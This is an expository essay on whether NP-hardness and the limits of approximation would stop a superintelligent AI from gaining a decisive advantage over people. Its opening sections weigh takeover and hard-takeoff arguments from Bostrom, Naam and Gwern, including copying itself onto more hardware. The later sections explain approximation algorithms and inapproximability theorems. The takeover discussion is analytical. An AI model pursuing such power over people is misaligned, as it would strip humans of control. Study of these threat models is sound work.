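# Approximation, satisficing and the limits of near-optimal strategy

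## The argument from intractability and the notions it uses

An optimization problem is the task of picking the best option from a defined set by a defined measure, such as the shortest delivery route or the lightest bridge that will carry a given load. Often the set is finite, so a computer could in principle examine every option, but for many such problems nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the problem grows. Some writers argue from this that if no agent can find the best plans, a machine far more intelligent than people would still plan only a little better than they do, and could not overpower them by planning. Whether that follows depends on how good inexact solutions can be, how much the best human work can be improved, and how much advantage a slightly better plan gives.

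### A delivery route

A van leaves a depot, makes a number of deliveries and drives back. The depot, the addresses and the distances between them make up one *instance*, or concrete case, of the traveling salesman problem. Any route that visits every address once is a *solution*, and the shortest such route is the *optimum*. An *exact method* always finds an optimum and proves that nothing better exists. A *heuristic* usually finds good solutions but proves nothing about how good they are. Always driving to the nearest unvisited address is a heuristic. It is quick to apply, but it sometimes leaves a few addresses at opposite ends of town until last.

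The crudest exact method measures the route for every possible order of deliveries. Ten deliveries have 3,628,800 possible orders, which a computer measuring a billion routes a second would check in about four thousandths of a second. Fifteen deliveries would take it 22 minutes, twenty would take 77 years, and twenty-five would take about 490 million years. A route has the same length in both directions, so one could halve these times, but that makes little difference. Faster machines don't help much either. In a year, this computer could handle 18 deliveries, and one a million times faster could handle 23.

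The failure of this method does not show that the problem is hard, because cleverer exact methods rule out whole families of routes without measuring each one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. It was 855,597 units long. By June researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004 they raised that bound to 855,597, which proved his route optimal. The proof took the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer.

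### P, NP and the worst case

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a route under 500 kilometers?" belongs to NP because a proposed route can be checked by adding up its legs. If the answer is no, there may be no comparably short evidence.

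A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast exact method for it would yield one for all of them. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard. The essay *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* lists many everyday tasks that are also NP-hard in their general forms, including packing a suitcase under a weight limit and timetabling exams without clashes. For any NP-hard problem, no known method is both fast and exact on all instances, and none exists if P differs from NP.

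Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, but the question is still open. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. Their running time would refute a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) described the hypothesis as safe to give up, although its author had not verified the proof himself.

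The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it does not resolve P versus NP. The algorithm also has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store. In November both companies released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P≠NP. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, researchers had regarded this analogue since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P≠NP itself.

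NP-hardness describes a problem's *worst case*. By this standard, an algorithm that solves 99 out of 100 instances within a second but stalls on the last is not fast. The *typical case*, meaning the kind of instance that comes up in practice, may be quite different. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern illustrates this in *Complexity no Bar to AI* with two sorting algorithms. Merge sort has the better worst-case guarantee, but programmers often prefer Quicksort because it is usually faster, even though an adversary can choose an input that slows it down badly.

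### Three measures of distance from the best

Suppose that the shortest route any human planner has found for one instance is 105 units long, a heuristic finds a route of 101 units, and the optimum is 100 units.

The *optimality gap* is the measured distance between a solution and the optimum for that instance. It is 1% for the heuristic's route and 5% for the human one. When nobody knows the optimum, people measure from a proven bound instead, and the true gap can be no larger than the result. In June 2003, Helsgaun's route was 69 units above the bound, a gap of about 0.008%, and the true gap later turned out to be zero.

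An algorithm's *approximation ratio* is the proven worst-case factor, across all instances, between its solution and the optimum. If a theorem guarantees that the heuristic never returns a route more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest, its ratio is 1.5. Here the shortest route costs 100, so the theorem guarantees only a cost of at most 150, but the heuristic returned a route costing 101. A poor ratio is no evidence of poor results on the instances people care about.

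*Headroom* is the largest improvement that any agent could make on the best human solution, as a share of that solution's cost or value. Here it is 5 out of 105, so no agent, however intelligent, can improve on the human route by more than 4.8%. The heuristic already saves 3.8%, so finding the optimum would add only the remaining fifth of the headroom.

Headroom cannot exceed 100% when the aim is to reduce a quantity that cannot fall below zero, but it has no such limit when the aim is to increase one. If the best human design yields 100 and the best possible design yields 400, for example, the headroom is 300%. Headroom also depends on how the problem is framed. The 4.8% assumes one van, this depot and these addresses. Moving the depot would create a different problem with a different optimum.

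### The argument in four premises

In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let its holder take control of the world. A *decisive advantage*, in the same sense, is a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all opposition. The argument from intractability is that superior planning and design would not give an AI such a lead:

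1. Strategy and design contain NP-hard problems.
2. No agent can solve large instances of these problems exactly.
3. The inexact solutions that remain leave a powerful agent only slightly above humans.
4. Slightly better solutions give only slightly more power.

An early source is a pair of guest posts by the science fiction writer Ramez Naam on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. Hertling (2014) replied to them soon afterwards, in February 2014, in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argues against the "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a more intelligent AI, which designs a still more intelligent one, in ever shorter steps. He thinks this scenario is almost certainly wrong because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His main example is chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown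 trillions of times since the 1950s, but the exact equations still can't be solved for systems of more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, which may be wrong, and even the fastest need computation that grows with the square of the system's size.

Naam then argues that if designing minds also scales quadratically, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, that successor could manage only a further 19%, and the whole series of gains would at most double the first AI's intelligence. These figures come from taking repeated square roots. The first step multiplies intelligence by √2, or about 1.41, and the next by the square root of that, about 1.19. Since the exponents ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, the gains multiply out to 2.

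In the original version, which Gwern quotes, the AI could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. The 70% seems to be the same √2 divided by the AI's own level of 2 instead of the team's level of 1. Gwern objects that an AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent, using almost no resources.

The second post, which Gwern also quotes, uses a reader's spreadsheet to test several rates of increasing difficulty. Almost any rate steeper than linear made growth level off. The models included better hardware that the AI designs for itself, but not the general improvement of hardware over time. Gwern objects that growth levels off because the supply of computation is held fixed. One could equally read the curves as showing that each doubling of intelligence requires more computation than the last, and then ask how much computation an agent could get.

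Naam's argument assumes less than the four premises do, and differs from them in targeting the speed of self-improvement. His curves require only diminishing returns, not NP-hardness, because work that grows with the square of the input is in P. His second post uses the traveling salesman problem as an example of something worse. An AI that improved slowly but stopped well above the human level would fit his account of the curves, which leaves open how much power it would have. By September 2026 he was making the case on other grounds. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he argues largely from data on how AI research is going, and estimates that the loop of self-improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

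### Gwern's reconstruction, and where each premise meets its test

Gwern gives the clearest account of how hard problems are supposed to lead to small consequences, laying out the argument in eight steps in order to attack it. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are in difficult complexity classes such as NP-hard (step 1). Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes (2), so the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than the rest (3). Solving slightly larger ones brings slightly greater rewards (4), which have small long-term consequences (5). The remaining steps apply this reasoning to a single AI, then to all AIs together, and lead to the conclusion that AI will change little. Gwern accepts that the argument is valid but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false.

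The four premises compress this and change it in two places. Premise 1 is only that strategy and design contain hard problems, which is easier to defend than a claim about "most tasks". Premise 3 is about the quality of solutions, while Gwern's third step is about the size of the problems that an agent can solve. The quality version is closer to what happens in practice, since a haulage firm with ten thousand addresses sends its vans out on a decent route rather than giving up.

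Gwern objects to premise 1 because the hardness proofs are about a different task from the one an agent has. They generally concern finding an exactly optimal answer, with a deterministic method, on the worst instance of a fully general problem, and an agent may be able to drop any of those conditions. It may also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that steers worse than a human worker does fine once someone has put lines or barcodes on the floor. The section on practical solvers covers how often real instances escape the worst case, and whether premise 2 holds. The section on satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard, covers whether a sensible agent would look for the optimum in the first place.

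Gwern responds to the claim that the best agent gets only slightly further by noting that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one has better code, specialized chips and far more machines. How much these advantages help depends on how fast the difficulty grows. A million times more computation took the brute-force route planner from 18 deliveries to 23, whereas it would let a method whose work grows with the square of the input handle an instance a thousand times larger.

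Four sections bear on premise 3. Those on approximation algorithms and inapproximability cover what theorems allow, and those on the quality of human solutions and AI-discovered designs cover measured results from people and machines. The premise poses a difficulty for both sides of the argument. Gwern emphasizes that approximate answers are often very close to optimal. If so, intractability is a weak barrier, but if human planners already use the same methods, they too are close to optimal and an AI has little room to improve on them. The AI would then be stuck just above the human level because near-optimal solutions are easy to find, not because of any theorem about hardness. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* makes the opposing point that decent solutions come quickly, but the work can grow exponentially as the standard rises. In the discussion under the essay, its author mostly agreed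 with Gwern and called complexity only a "soft limit in some circumstances".

Gwern criticizes premise 4 most heavily. He argues that small advantages can decide races and markets, and that they can accumulate. His example matches Magnus Carlsen, at his peak chess rating of about 2882, against a 2016 engine rated 3358. The rating formula gives the engine an expected score of 0.94 per game, which, ignoring draws, implies a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. The section on the value of small gains examines whether this carries over from games to the economy and war. The section on approximate equilibria considers an opponent who actively looks for the flaw in a nearly optimal strategy.

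Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if an AI's power over people would have to come from solving such problems better than they do. Gwern points out that software can be copied onto as much hardware as is available, which is an advantage even if it plans no better than a human. Others reply that a plan for prevailing may only need to be adequate. The section on whether decisive advantage needs near-optimal plans examines this last point.

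## Approximation algorithms: what can be guaranteed quickly

An approximation algorithm is a polynomial-time method with a proven approximation ratio. This ratio limits how much anyone could improve on the algorithm's solution, so it is directly relevant to premise 3, that inexact solutions leave a powerful agent only slightly better than humans.

The four problems in this section are all NP-hard, so a fast exact method for one could be used to solve the others. Approximation methods don't always carry over, because translating one problem into another preserves the optimum but may turn a near-optimal solution into a poor one. Suppose an organizer wants the largest possible group from 1,000 people such that no two members are enemies. This means leaving out as few people as possible while removing at least one person from every pair of enemies. If the largest such group has 10 members, the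 organizer must leave out at least 990 people. Leaving out 999 is within 1% of that optimum, but it produces a group of one instead of ten. Researchers therefore have to study each problem separately, and the guarantees range from errors as small as one likes to factors that grow with the size of the instance.

### Knapsack: as close as one likes

The knapsack problem is to choose items, each with a weight and a value, to maximize the total value without exceeding a weight limit. One exact method builds a table that lists, for every total value, the lightest load worth exactly that much. It updates the table for one item at a time, then picks the highest value whose load is within the limit. The running time is proportional to the number of items times the number of table entries. This is not polynomial in the length of the input, because adding one digit to every value makes the input only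 slightly longer but the table ten times longer.

Rounding the values shortens the table. Take a truck that can carry 10 tonnes, and four items:

| Item | Weight (tonnes) | Value ($) | Value in whole hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 538 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 395 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 598 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 449 | 4 |

The best load is B and C, worth $993. With the original values, the table has 1,981 entries, one for each total from 0 to 1,980. Rounding the values down to whole hundreds reduces it to 18. Adding item A creates an entry for 5 hundreds at 5 tonnes. Adding B creates one for 3 at 4 tonnes and one for 8 (A and B together) at 9 tonnes. Adding C gives a second load worth 8, B and C, but it weighs 10 tonnes, so the table keeps the lighter load, A and B. Adding D makes a load worth 9 possible, A and D at exactly 10 tonnes, and every load worth more is too heavy. The algorithm returns A and D,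 whose true value is $987, or 0.6% below the optimum. If the values are rounded down to whole tens instead, the table has 196 entries and the algorithm finds B and C.

The general guarantee follows from a bound on the value lost to rounding. Rounding the values of *n* items down to multiples of *K* lowers each by less than *K*, so it lowers the value of any load by less than *nK*. The algorithm finds the load with the highest rounded value, and that load's true value is therefore less than *nK* below the optimum. To keep the relative error under ε, let *V* be the value of the most valuable item that fits in the truck and set *K* = ε*V*/*n*. The loss is then less than ε*V*, which is at most ε times the optimum because the truck could carry that item alone.

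With this choice each rounded value is at most *n*/ε, so the table has about *n*²/ε entries and the calculation takes about *n*³/ε steps. For 100 items and an error of 1%, that is 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. An error of 0.1% takes one second. Cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the number of steps by ten, which is manageable until the error is so small that the rounding no longer shortens the table. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim published the first method of this kind in 1975.

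An *approximation scheme* is a method that accepts any error above zero and runs in polynomial time for each fixed error. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora found one for the traveling salesman problem when the addresses are points in a plane and distances are measured in straight lines. His algorithm divides the map into nested squares and considers only tours that cross the sides of each square at a limited number of set points. It finds the best such tour by solving the smallest squares first and combining the results. Adding crossing points shortens the detours needed to reach them but increases the computation.

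Reducing the error increases the running time far more in Arora's scheme than in the knapsack one. The running time of Arora's scheme is roughly the number of addresses times a power of the logarithm of that number, and the exponent grows in proportion to 1/ε. If the exponent were exactly 1/ε, then for 1,000 addresses the logarithmic factor would be about 250 million at an error of 10% and about 10⁸⁴ at an error of 1%. So a scheme can get as close to the optimum as one likes in theory and still be too slow to use in practice.

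### Christofides' algorithm: at most half as long again

Distances by road usually satisfy the *triangle inequality* even though roads are not straight lines, which means that going directly from one place to another is never longer than going via a third. The traveling salesman problem is called *metric* when its distances satisfy this condition. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov each found an algorithm for it with an approximation ratio of 3/2.

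The algorithm starts with the shortest *spanning tree*, which is the shortest set of connections that links all the places without forming a loop. It can find this tree quickly by repeatedly adding the shortest connection that doesn't close a loop. Azarmehr and Behnezhad (2026) recall in *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* that this tree is no longer than the optimal tour, because removing one leg from the tour leaves a path that is itself a spanning tree. A van can therefore visit every place and return to the start by driving along each connection of the tree twice, out and back, and this trip is at most twice as long as the optimal tour. The van can also skip any place it has already visited, which by the triangle inequality never lengthens the trip.

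Azarmehr and Behnezhad show how to estimate the length of the shortest tour to within a factor slightly below 2 without reading all the distances. There are about *n*² distances between *n* places, and the share their algorithm reads shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. However, the algorithm estimates only the length and does not produce a route.

Christofides improved the guarantee from 2 to 3/2 by avoiding driving every connection in the spanning tree twice. If a network is connected and every place has an even number of connections, a van can drive along each connection exactly once and end where it began. A spanning tree usually has some places with an odd number of connections. The number of these places is always even, because every connection has two ends, so the algorithm can pair them up. It adds a direct connection within each pair, choosing the pairs so that the total added length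 is as small as possible. Jack Edmonds's method finds the best pairing in polynomial time.

The best pairing is at most half as long as the optimal tour. Skipping every place on the optimal tour that is not odd gives a tour of the odd places, which by the triangle inequality is no longer than the original. The new tour has an even number of legs, so every second leg gives one pairing of the odd places and the remaining legs give another. Together the two pairings are no longer than the optimal tour, so the shorter one is at most half as long, and the best pairing is no longer than that. The tree is no longer than the optimal tour, so the tree and the best pairing together are at most 3/2 of the optimum.

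For example, a depot might stand in the middle of town with four addresses one kilometer away to the north, east, south and west. The shortest spanning tree joins each address to the depot and is 4 km long. Each address has one connection, an odd number, so the algorithm must pair up all four. It can pair north with east and south with west, which adds 2.83 km. The van can then drive from the depot to the east and north addresses, back through the depot to the west and south addresses, and home, a total of 6.83 km. Going straight from north to west instead of via the depot shortens this to 6.24 km, which is the optimum. The theorem guaranteed only that the route would be no longer than 9.36 km. On other instances, Christofides' algorithm can produce routes arbitrarily close to 50% longer than the optimum.

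### Forty years and a very small improvement

Researchers expected to improve on 3/2 soon, but the ratio stood for four decades, according to an International Mathematical Union article on Shayan Oveis Gharan's work (2026). Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan (2021) then proved a ratio of 3/2 − ε, for some ε greater than 10⁻³⁶, in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP*. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Break Traveling Salesperson Record* (2020) put the gain at "0.2 billionth of a trillionth of a trillionth of a percent". If the shortest tour were as long as the observable universe is wide, an improvement of 10⁻³⁶ would reduce the guaranteed maximum length by about a nanometer.

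Their algorithm keeps Christofides' pairing step and changes the tree. The shortest tree may leave odd places that can only be paired by long legs, so a slightly longer tree could give a shorter route overall. To choose the tree, the algorithm first solves a *relaxation*, an easier version of the problem with some condition dropped. Here, a route no longer has to include each leg entirely or not at all. It can include fractions of legs, provided that the fractions at each address add up to 2 and those leading out of any group of addresses add up to at least 2. The algorithm then draws a spanning tree at random, including each leg with a probability close to its fraction. It is called the max entropy algorithm because the draw is otherwise as random as possible.

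Later work has increased the saving, but it is still too small to matter to a haulier. According to *Dual Charging for Half-Integral TSP* (Klein and Taziki, 2025), Gurvits, Klein and Leake raised it to 10⁻³⁴. *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, claims a further increase.

These figures are what researchers can prove, which may be far from how the algorithm performs. Klein and Taziki note that on the worst known instances, max entropy gives a route 1.375 times the optimum. Its true worst case could lie anywhere between that and almost 1.5. For instances where the relaxation uses only whole and half legs, they lowered the proven ratio from 1.49993 to 1.49776 by finding a better way to bound the length of the pairing, without changing the algorithm. For a subclass of these instances, *Maximum Entropy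 is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (2026) proves a ratio of about 1.43.

Other special cases have also been easier to approximate than the general problem. In *graphic* TSP, the distance between two places in a network is the smallest number of links needed to get from one to the other. Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026), in *Approximating Graphic TSP by b-Matchings*, proved a ratio of 89/64, or about 1.391. They describe this as the first improvement in 14 years on the previous best ratio, which was 1.4.

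For general metric instances, one limit on the method is the *integrality gap*, the largest possible ratio between the shortest real route and the relaxation's optimum. Yamanaka (2025) explains in *TSP integrality gap via 2-edge-connected multisubgraph problem under coincident IP optima* that researchers conjecture this gap is exactly 4/3, but nobody has proved it. Gupta and colleagues add that the conjecture is open even for graphic instances. A proof that some real route is always at most a third longer than the relaxed one would not automatically provide a fast way to find it. Hardness proofs, which the next section covers, currently rule out only ratios below 123/122, so there is a wide range of ratios that nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can guarantee.

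### Max-Cut: a constant from a relaxation

The Max-Cut problem is to split the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. Suppose five people sit in a ring and each quarrels with both neighbors. Dividing them between two rooms can separate at most four of the five quarreling pairs, because separating all five would require people to alternate between rooms all the way around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people.

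Assigning each node to one of two groups by coin toss separates each connected pair with probability 1/2, so on average it cuts half the connections. The optimum can't cut more than all of them, so the expected ratio to the optimum is at least 0.5. For about two decades nobody could prove a better constant, until Michel Goemans and David Williamson reached 0.878 in the mid-1990s.

They first wrote the problem in numbers, giving each node the value +1 or −1 according to its group. For two connected nodes with values *x* and *y*, the expression (1 − *xy*)/2 equals 1 if the nodes are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same group. The size of the cut is the sum of this expression over all connections. Maximizing this sum by choosing +1 or −1 for each node is the original NP-hard problem.

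The relaxation gives each node an arrow of length 1, with all the arrows starting at the same point in a space that has as many dimensions as there are nodes. The product *xy* becomes cos θ, where θ is the angle between two arrows, so a connection contributes (1 − cos θ)/2. As before, arrows in the same direction contribute 0 and opposite arrows contribute 1, but angles in between now contribute values between 0 and 1. This is a *semidefinite program*, a type of problem that algorithms can solve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Its optimum is at least as large as the best cut, because every cut corresponds to an arrangement in which all the arrows lie along a single line.

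The algorithm then uses the arrows to split the nodes into two groups. It picks a random flat surface through the arrows' common starting point (a plane in three dimensions, a *hyperplane* in more) and groups the nodes by which side their arrows lie on. For any two nodes, the hyperplane crosses the flat sheet containing both their arrows in a line through the starting point, and every direction of that line is equally likely. The line separates the two arrows exactly when it passes through the angle θ between them, which happens with probability θ/π, with θ in radians.

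Each connection therefore contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxation and an average of θ/π to the actual cut. The ratio of the second to the first is

2θ / (π(1 − cos θ)).

At a right angle and at 180° this ratio is 1. Between those angles it is lower, and setting its derivative to zero gives 1 − cos θ = θ sin θ, which holds at about 133.6°. At that angle the connection contributes 0.845 to the relaxation and is cut with probability 0.742, which gives the lowest ratio at any angle, 0.878. Every connection in any network therefore retains at least 87.8% of its contribution on average. Summed over all connections, the expected cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxation's optimum, and hence at least 0.878 times the best cut. Because this guarantee holds only on average, one can draw many hyperplanes and keep the best result.

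For the ring of five people, the best arrangement puts neighbors at 144° to each other, which gives the relaxation an optimum of about 4.52. A random hyperplane separates each quarreling pair with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so the expected cut is 4. Since no cut can exceed 4, practically every hyperplane produces an optimal one. The relaxation also proves that a cut of 4 is optimal without any search, because a cut is a whole number and can't be larger than 4.52. A relaxation therefore gives each instance its own bound on the optimality gap, which is often much better than the general ratio.

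Relaxations of this kind have uses well beyond Max-Cut. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, cover Max-Cut at the start of a chapter on detecting communities in networks. No fast algorithm can guarantee better than 0.878 for Max-Cut if P differs from NP and the Unique Games Conjecture holds. That conjecture, which Subhash Khot made in 2002, is that a certain constraint problem is NP-hard to approximate even crudely. OpenAI published a claimed proof in October 2026. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, lists it as having a formal version for computer checking but no peer review.

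### Set cover: a factor that grows

A telephone company wants to cover *n* villages with as few masts as possible, and it knows which villages each possible site would cover. This is the *set cover* problem. The *greedy* algorithm repeatedly picks the site that would cover the most remaining villages, until every village is covered.

Suppose *k* is the fewest masts that can cover all *n* villages. At any stage, those *k* masts would together cover every remaining village, so at least one of them would cover at least 1/*k* of the remainder. The greedy choice covers at least as many. Each mast therefore leaves at most a share 1 − 1/*k* of the uncovered villages, and after *t* masts at most *n*(1 − 1/*k*)ᵗ villages remain, which is less than *n*e^(−*t*/*k*). Once *t* reaches *k* ln *n*, fewer than one village remains uncovered, which means none do. So the greedy algorithm needs at most *k* ln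 *n* masts, rounded up.

The ratio is thus about ln *n*, the natural logarithm of the number of villages. It is about 6.9 for a thousand villages and 13.8 for a million. Doubling the number of villages adds about 0.7.

Greedy choices can go wrong in this way. For example, 14 villages might lie in two rows of seven, with one site that covers the whole first row and another that covers the whole second row. Masts at those two sites are enough. Three other sites each cover part of both rows: one covers the first four villages of each row, another the next two, and another the last one. The greedy algorithm first picks the site that covers eight villages, because a row mast would cover only seven. Of the six villages left, the next site covers four and each row mast only three, so it picks that site, and then the last one for the same reason. It builds three masts instead of two. With two rows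 of 1,023 villages in the same pattern, it builds ten masts instead of two.

The theorem allows even worse results, up to 16 masts in the larger case. But a planner who tried every pair of sites would quickly find the right two, so instances on which the greedy algorithm does badly need not be hard for other fast methods. The next section considers whether any fast method can guarantee a factor much less than ln *n* on all instances.

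### What the guarantees imply for premise 3

Each ratio puts a ceiling on what any agent could gain over a person who runs the corresponding algorithm:

| Problem | Guarantee | Largest possible gain over the algorithm's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, error set to 1% | at least 99% of the best value | 1% more value |
| Metric traveling salesman | at most 3/2 of the shortest tour | 33% shorter |
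| Max-Cut | on average at least 0.878 of the best cut | 14% more connections cut |
| Set cover with 1,000 villages | at most about 6.9 times the fewest masts | 86% fewer masts |

Premise 3 is correct for the knapsack problem. Anyone with an ordinary computer can get within 1% of the optimum, or within 0.1% by waiting a little longer, so extra intelligence can gain almost nothing on the problem as stated. This is because good solutions are easy to find, not because exact ones are hard to find, so the same conclusion may not hold for another NP-hard problem.

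For the other three problems, the ceilings on the possible gain are too high to settle anything. A ceiling of 33% overstates the likely gain, because the guarantee covers the worst case and the algorithm usually does better on ordinary instances. Christofides' algorithm and the hyperplane method both found the optimum in the examples above, but small examples prove little about large ones. The section on practical solvers covers measured results. A planner can also start from the guaranteed solution, look for improvements and compare the result with the relaxation's bound for that instance.

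Even for the knapsack problem, the guarantee applies only to the problem as stated. The algorithm takes the weights and values as given, but a real shipper has to estimate them. In the truck example, the best load beat the second best by $6. If the shipper had valued item A at $545 instead of $538, an error of just over 1%, an exact solver would have chosen the wrong load. A planner could gain more from better estimates than from a better algorithm, and no approximation ratio limits that gain.

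## Inapproximability: where even good approximations are out of reach

An inapproximability theorem shows that, under an assumption such as P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio better than a given one. Premise 3 depends on such theorems because, even when finding an exact optimum is hard, a fast method might still always get within 1% of it.

### How a gap reduction works

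A *Hamiltonian cycle* is a round trip along the roads on a map that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether a map has one is NP-hard. A good approximation algorithm for the general traveling salesman problem, where distances need not satisfy the triangle inequality, would decide it.

Suppose a map has 100 towns, and the distance between two towns is 1 if a road joins them and 100,000 if none does. If the map has a Hamiltonian cycle, the shortest route is 100 long. If it has none, every route includes at least one leg of 100,000, so its length is at least 100,099. A fast algorithm with an approximation ratio of 1,000 would return a route no longer than 100,000 whenever the map has a Hamiltonian cycle, and one of at least 100,099 otherwise. We could therefore use the length of its route to tell quickly whether the map has a Hamiltonian cycle.

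The same trick works for any other ratio if the missing roads are long enough. So if P differs from NP, no fast algorithm for the general problem achieves a constant approximation ratio.

A *gap reduction* translates every yes instance of a hard problem into an instance with a good optimum and every no instance into one with a much worse optimum. Any approximation algorithm whose ratio is smaller than the gap can tell the two apart.

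The trick fails for metric distances. If two towns have a common neighbor one unit from each, the triangle inequality limits the distance between them to 2 units. With distances of 1 and 2, the shortest route through 100 towns has length 100 if the map has a Hamiltonian cycle and at least 101 if not. The gap is only 1%, and for a million towns it is 0.0001%. Ruling out a constant ratio for the metric problem requires starting from a problem that already has a constant gap.

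### The PCP theorem

Ordinary reductions to 3-SAT don't create such a gap. An unsatisfiable formula with a million clauses may have an assignment that satisfies 999,999 of them. The PCP theorem, which several groups of researchers proved in the early 1990s, provides a fast procedure that creates the gap by turning any formula into a new one. If the original is satisfiable, so is the new formula, but if it isn't, every assignment to the new formula violates at least a fixed share of its clauses, however long the formula is.

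PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but a checker normally has to read all of it, because a single violated clause could be anywhere. By the PCP theorem, one can rewrite the proof in a longer format that the checker can test by reading a fixed number of bits from a few random places. A correct proof always passes, and any attempt to prove a false claim fails at least half the time. The format relies on error-correcting codes, which spread each piece of information over many bits, so a false proof must have faults in many places.

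The spot check produces the gap. Each bit of the proof becomes a variable, and each random choice of places to check becomes a constraint, which is satisfied if the checker would accept the bits there. The number of possible choices grows only polynomially, so a computer can list all the constraints. If the claim is true, some assignment satisfies them all, but if it is false, every assignment violates at least half.

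The last step is to write the constraints as clauses of three terms. Suppose the checker reads ten bits. Each constraint then forbids at most 1,024 patterns. Forbidding one pattern takes a clause of ten terms, which splits into eight clauses of three. Each constraint therefore becomes at most 8,192 clauses, and at least one of them fails whenever the constraint does. If half the constraints fail, at least one clause in 16,384 fails too. With these figures, an algorithm that always came within 0.006% of the largest possible number of satisfied clauses would decide 3-SAT.

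### Håstad's theorem: nothing beats guessing

The 0.006% is a very weak limit. Johan Håstad found the exact one in the late 1990s.

Max-3-SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. If each clause contains three different variables, it fails for one of the eight combinations of their values. Setting every variable by a coin toss therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. An algorithm can guarantee at least 7/8 by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that gives the higher average number of satisfied clauses when the remaining variables are set at random.

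Heilman (2026), in *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT*, counts Max-3-SAT among the "approximation resistant" problems, for which no fast algorithm can guarantee a better result than random guessing. By Håstad's theorem, guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the optimum by any fixed margin is NP-hard, even for satisfiable formulas. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee satisfying 88% of the clauses, even when it is known that some assignment satisfies them all.

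The number 7/8 comes from a result about equations. Each equation specifies whether the sum of three variables, each 0 or 1, must be even or odd. Random values satisfy half the equations on average. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which some assignment satisfies almost all the equations from one in which no assignment satisfies noticeably more than half. The word "almost" is necessary because, when all the equations can be satisfied together, the elimination method from school algebra quickly finds a solution.

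Four of the eight combinations of values for three variables violate a given equation. Four clauses can replace the equation, each forbidding one of these combinations. An assignment that satisfies the equation satisfies all four clauses, and one that violates it satisfies three. An assignment that satisfies almost all the equations therefore satisfies almost all the clauses. If the best assignment satisfies only half the equations, it satisfies ½ × 1 + ½ × ¾ = 7/8 of the clauses. This proves the limit for formulas that are almost satisfiable, but Håstad needed a longer argument for fully satisfiable ones.

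The four clauses form a *gadget*, a small piece of one problem that represents a single constraint of another. Many inapproximability proofs combine Håstad's equations with a gadget for the problem in question.

### Proven limits and the best algorithms

The limits in this table hold if P differs from NP. The limits (1 − ε) ln *n* and *n*^(1−ε) hold for every fixed ε above zero.

| Problem | Best ratio of a fast algorithm | Ratios that no fast algorithm can guarantee |
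|---|---|---|
| Max-3-SAT | 7/8 | above 7/8 |
| Set cover, *n* villages | about ln *n* | (1 − ε) ln *n* |
| Clique, *n* people | about *n*(log log *n*)²/(log *n*)³ | *n*^(1−ε) |
| Vertex cover | 2 | below √2, about 1.414 |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | above 16/17, about 0.941 |
| Metric traveling salesman | just under 3/2 | below 111/110, about 1.009 |

For set cover, the limit matches the greedy algorithm, so no fast method can guarantee a noticeably smaller factor on all instances.

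The clique problem is to find the largest group, among *n* people, who all know each other. It is equivalent to the organizer's problem of finding the largest group without enemies, since "knows" can stand for "is not an enemy of". Returning a single person guarantees a ratio of *n*, and the best known polynomial-time algorithm improves on this only by a power of the logarithm of *n*. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a ratio of *n*^0.99.

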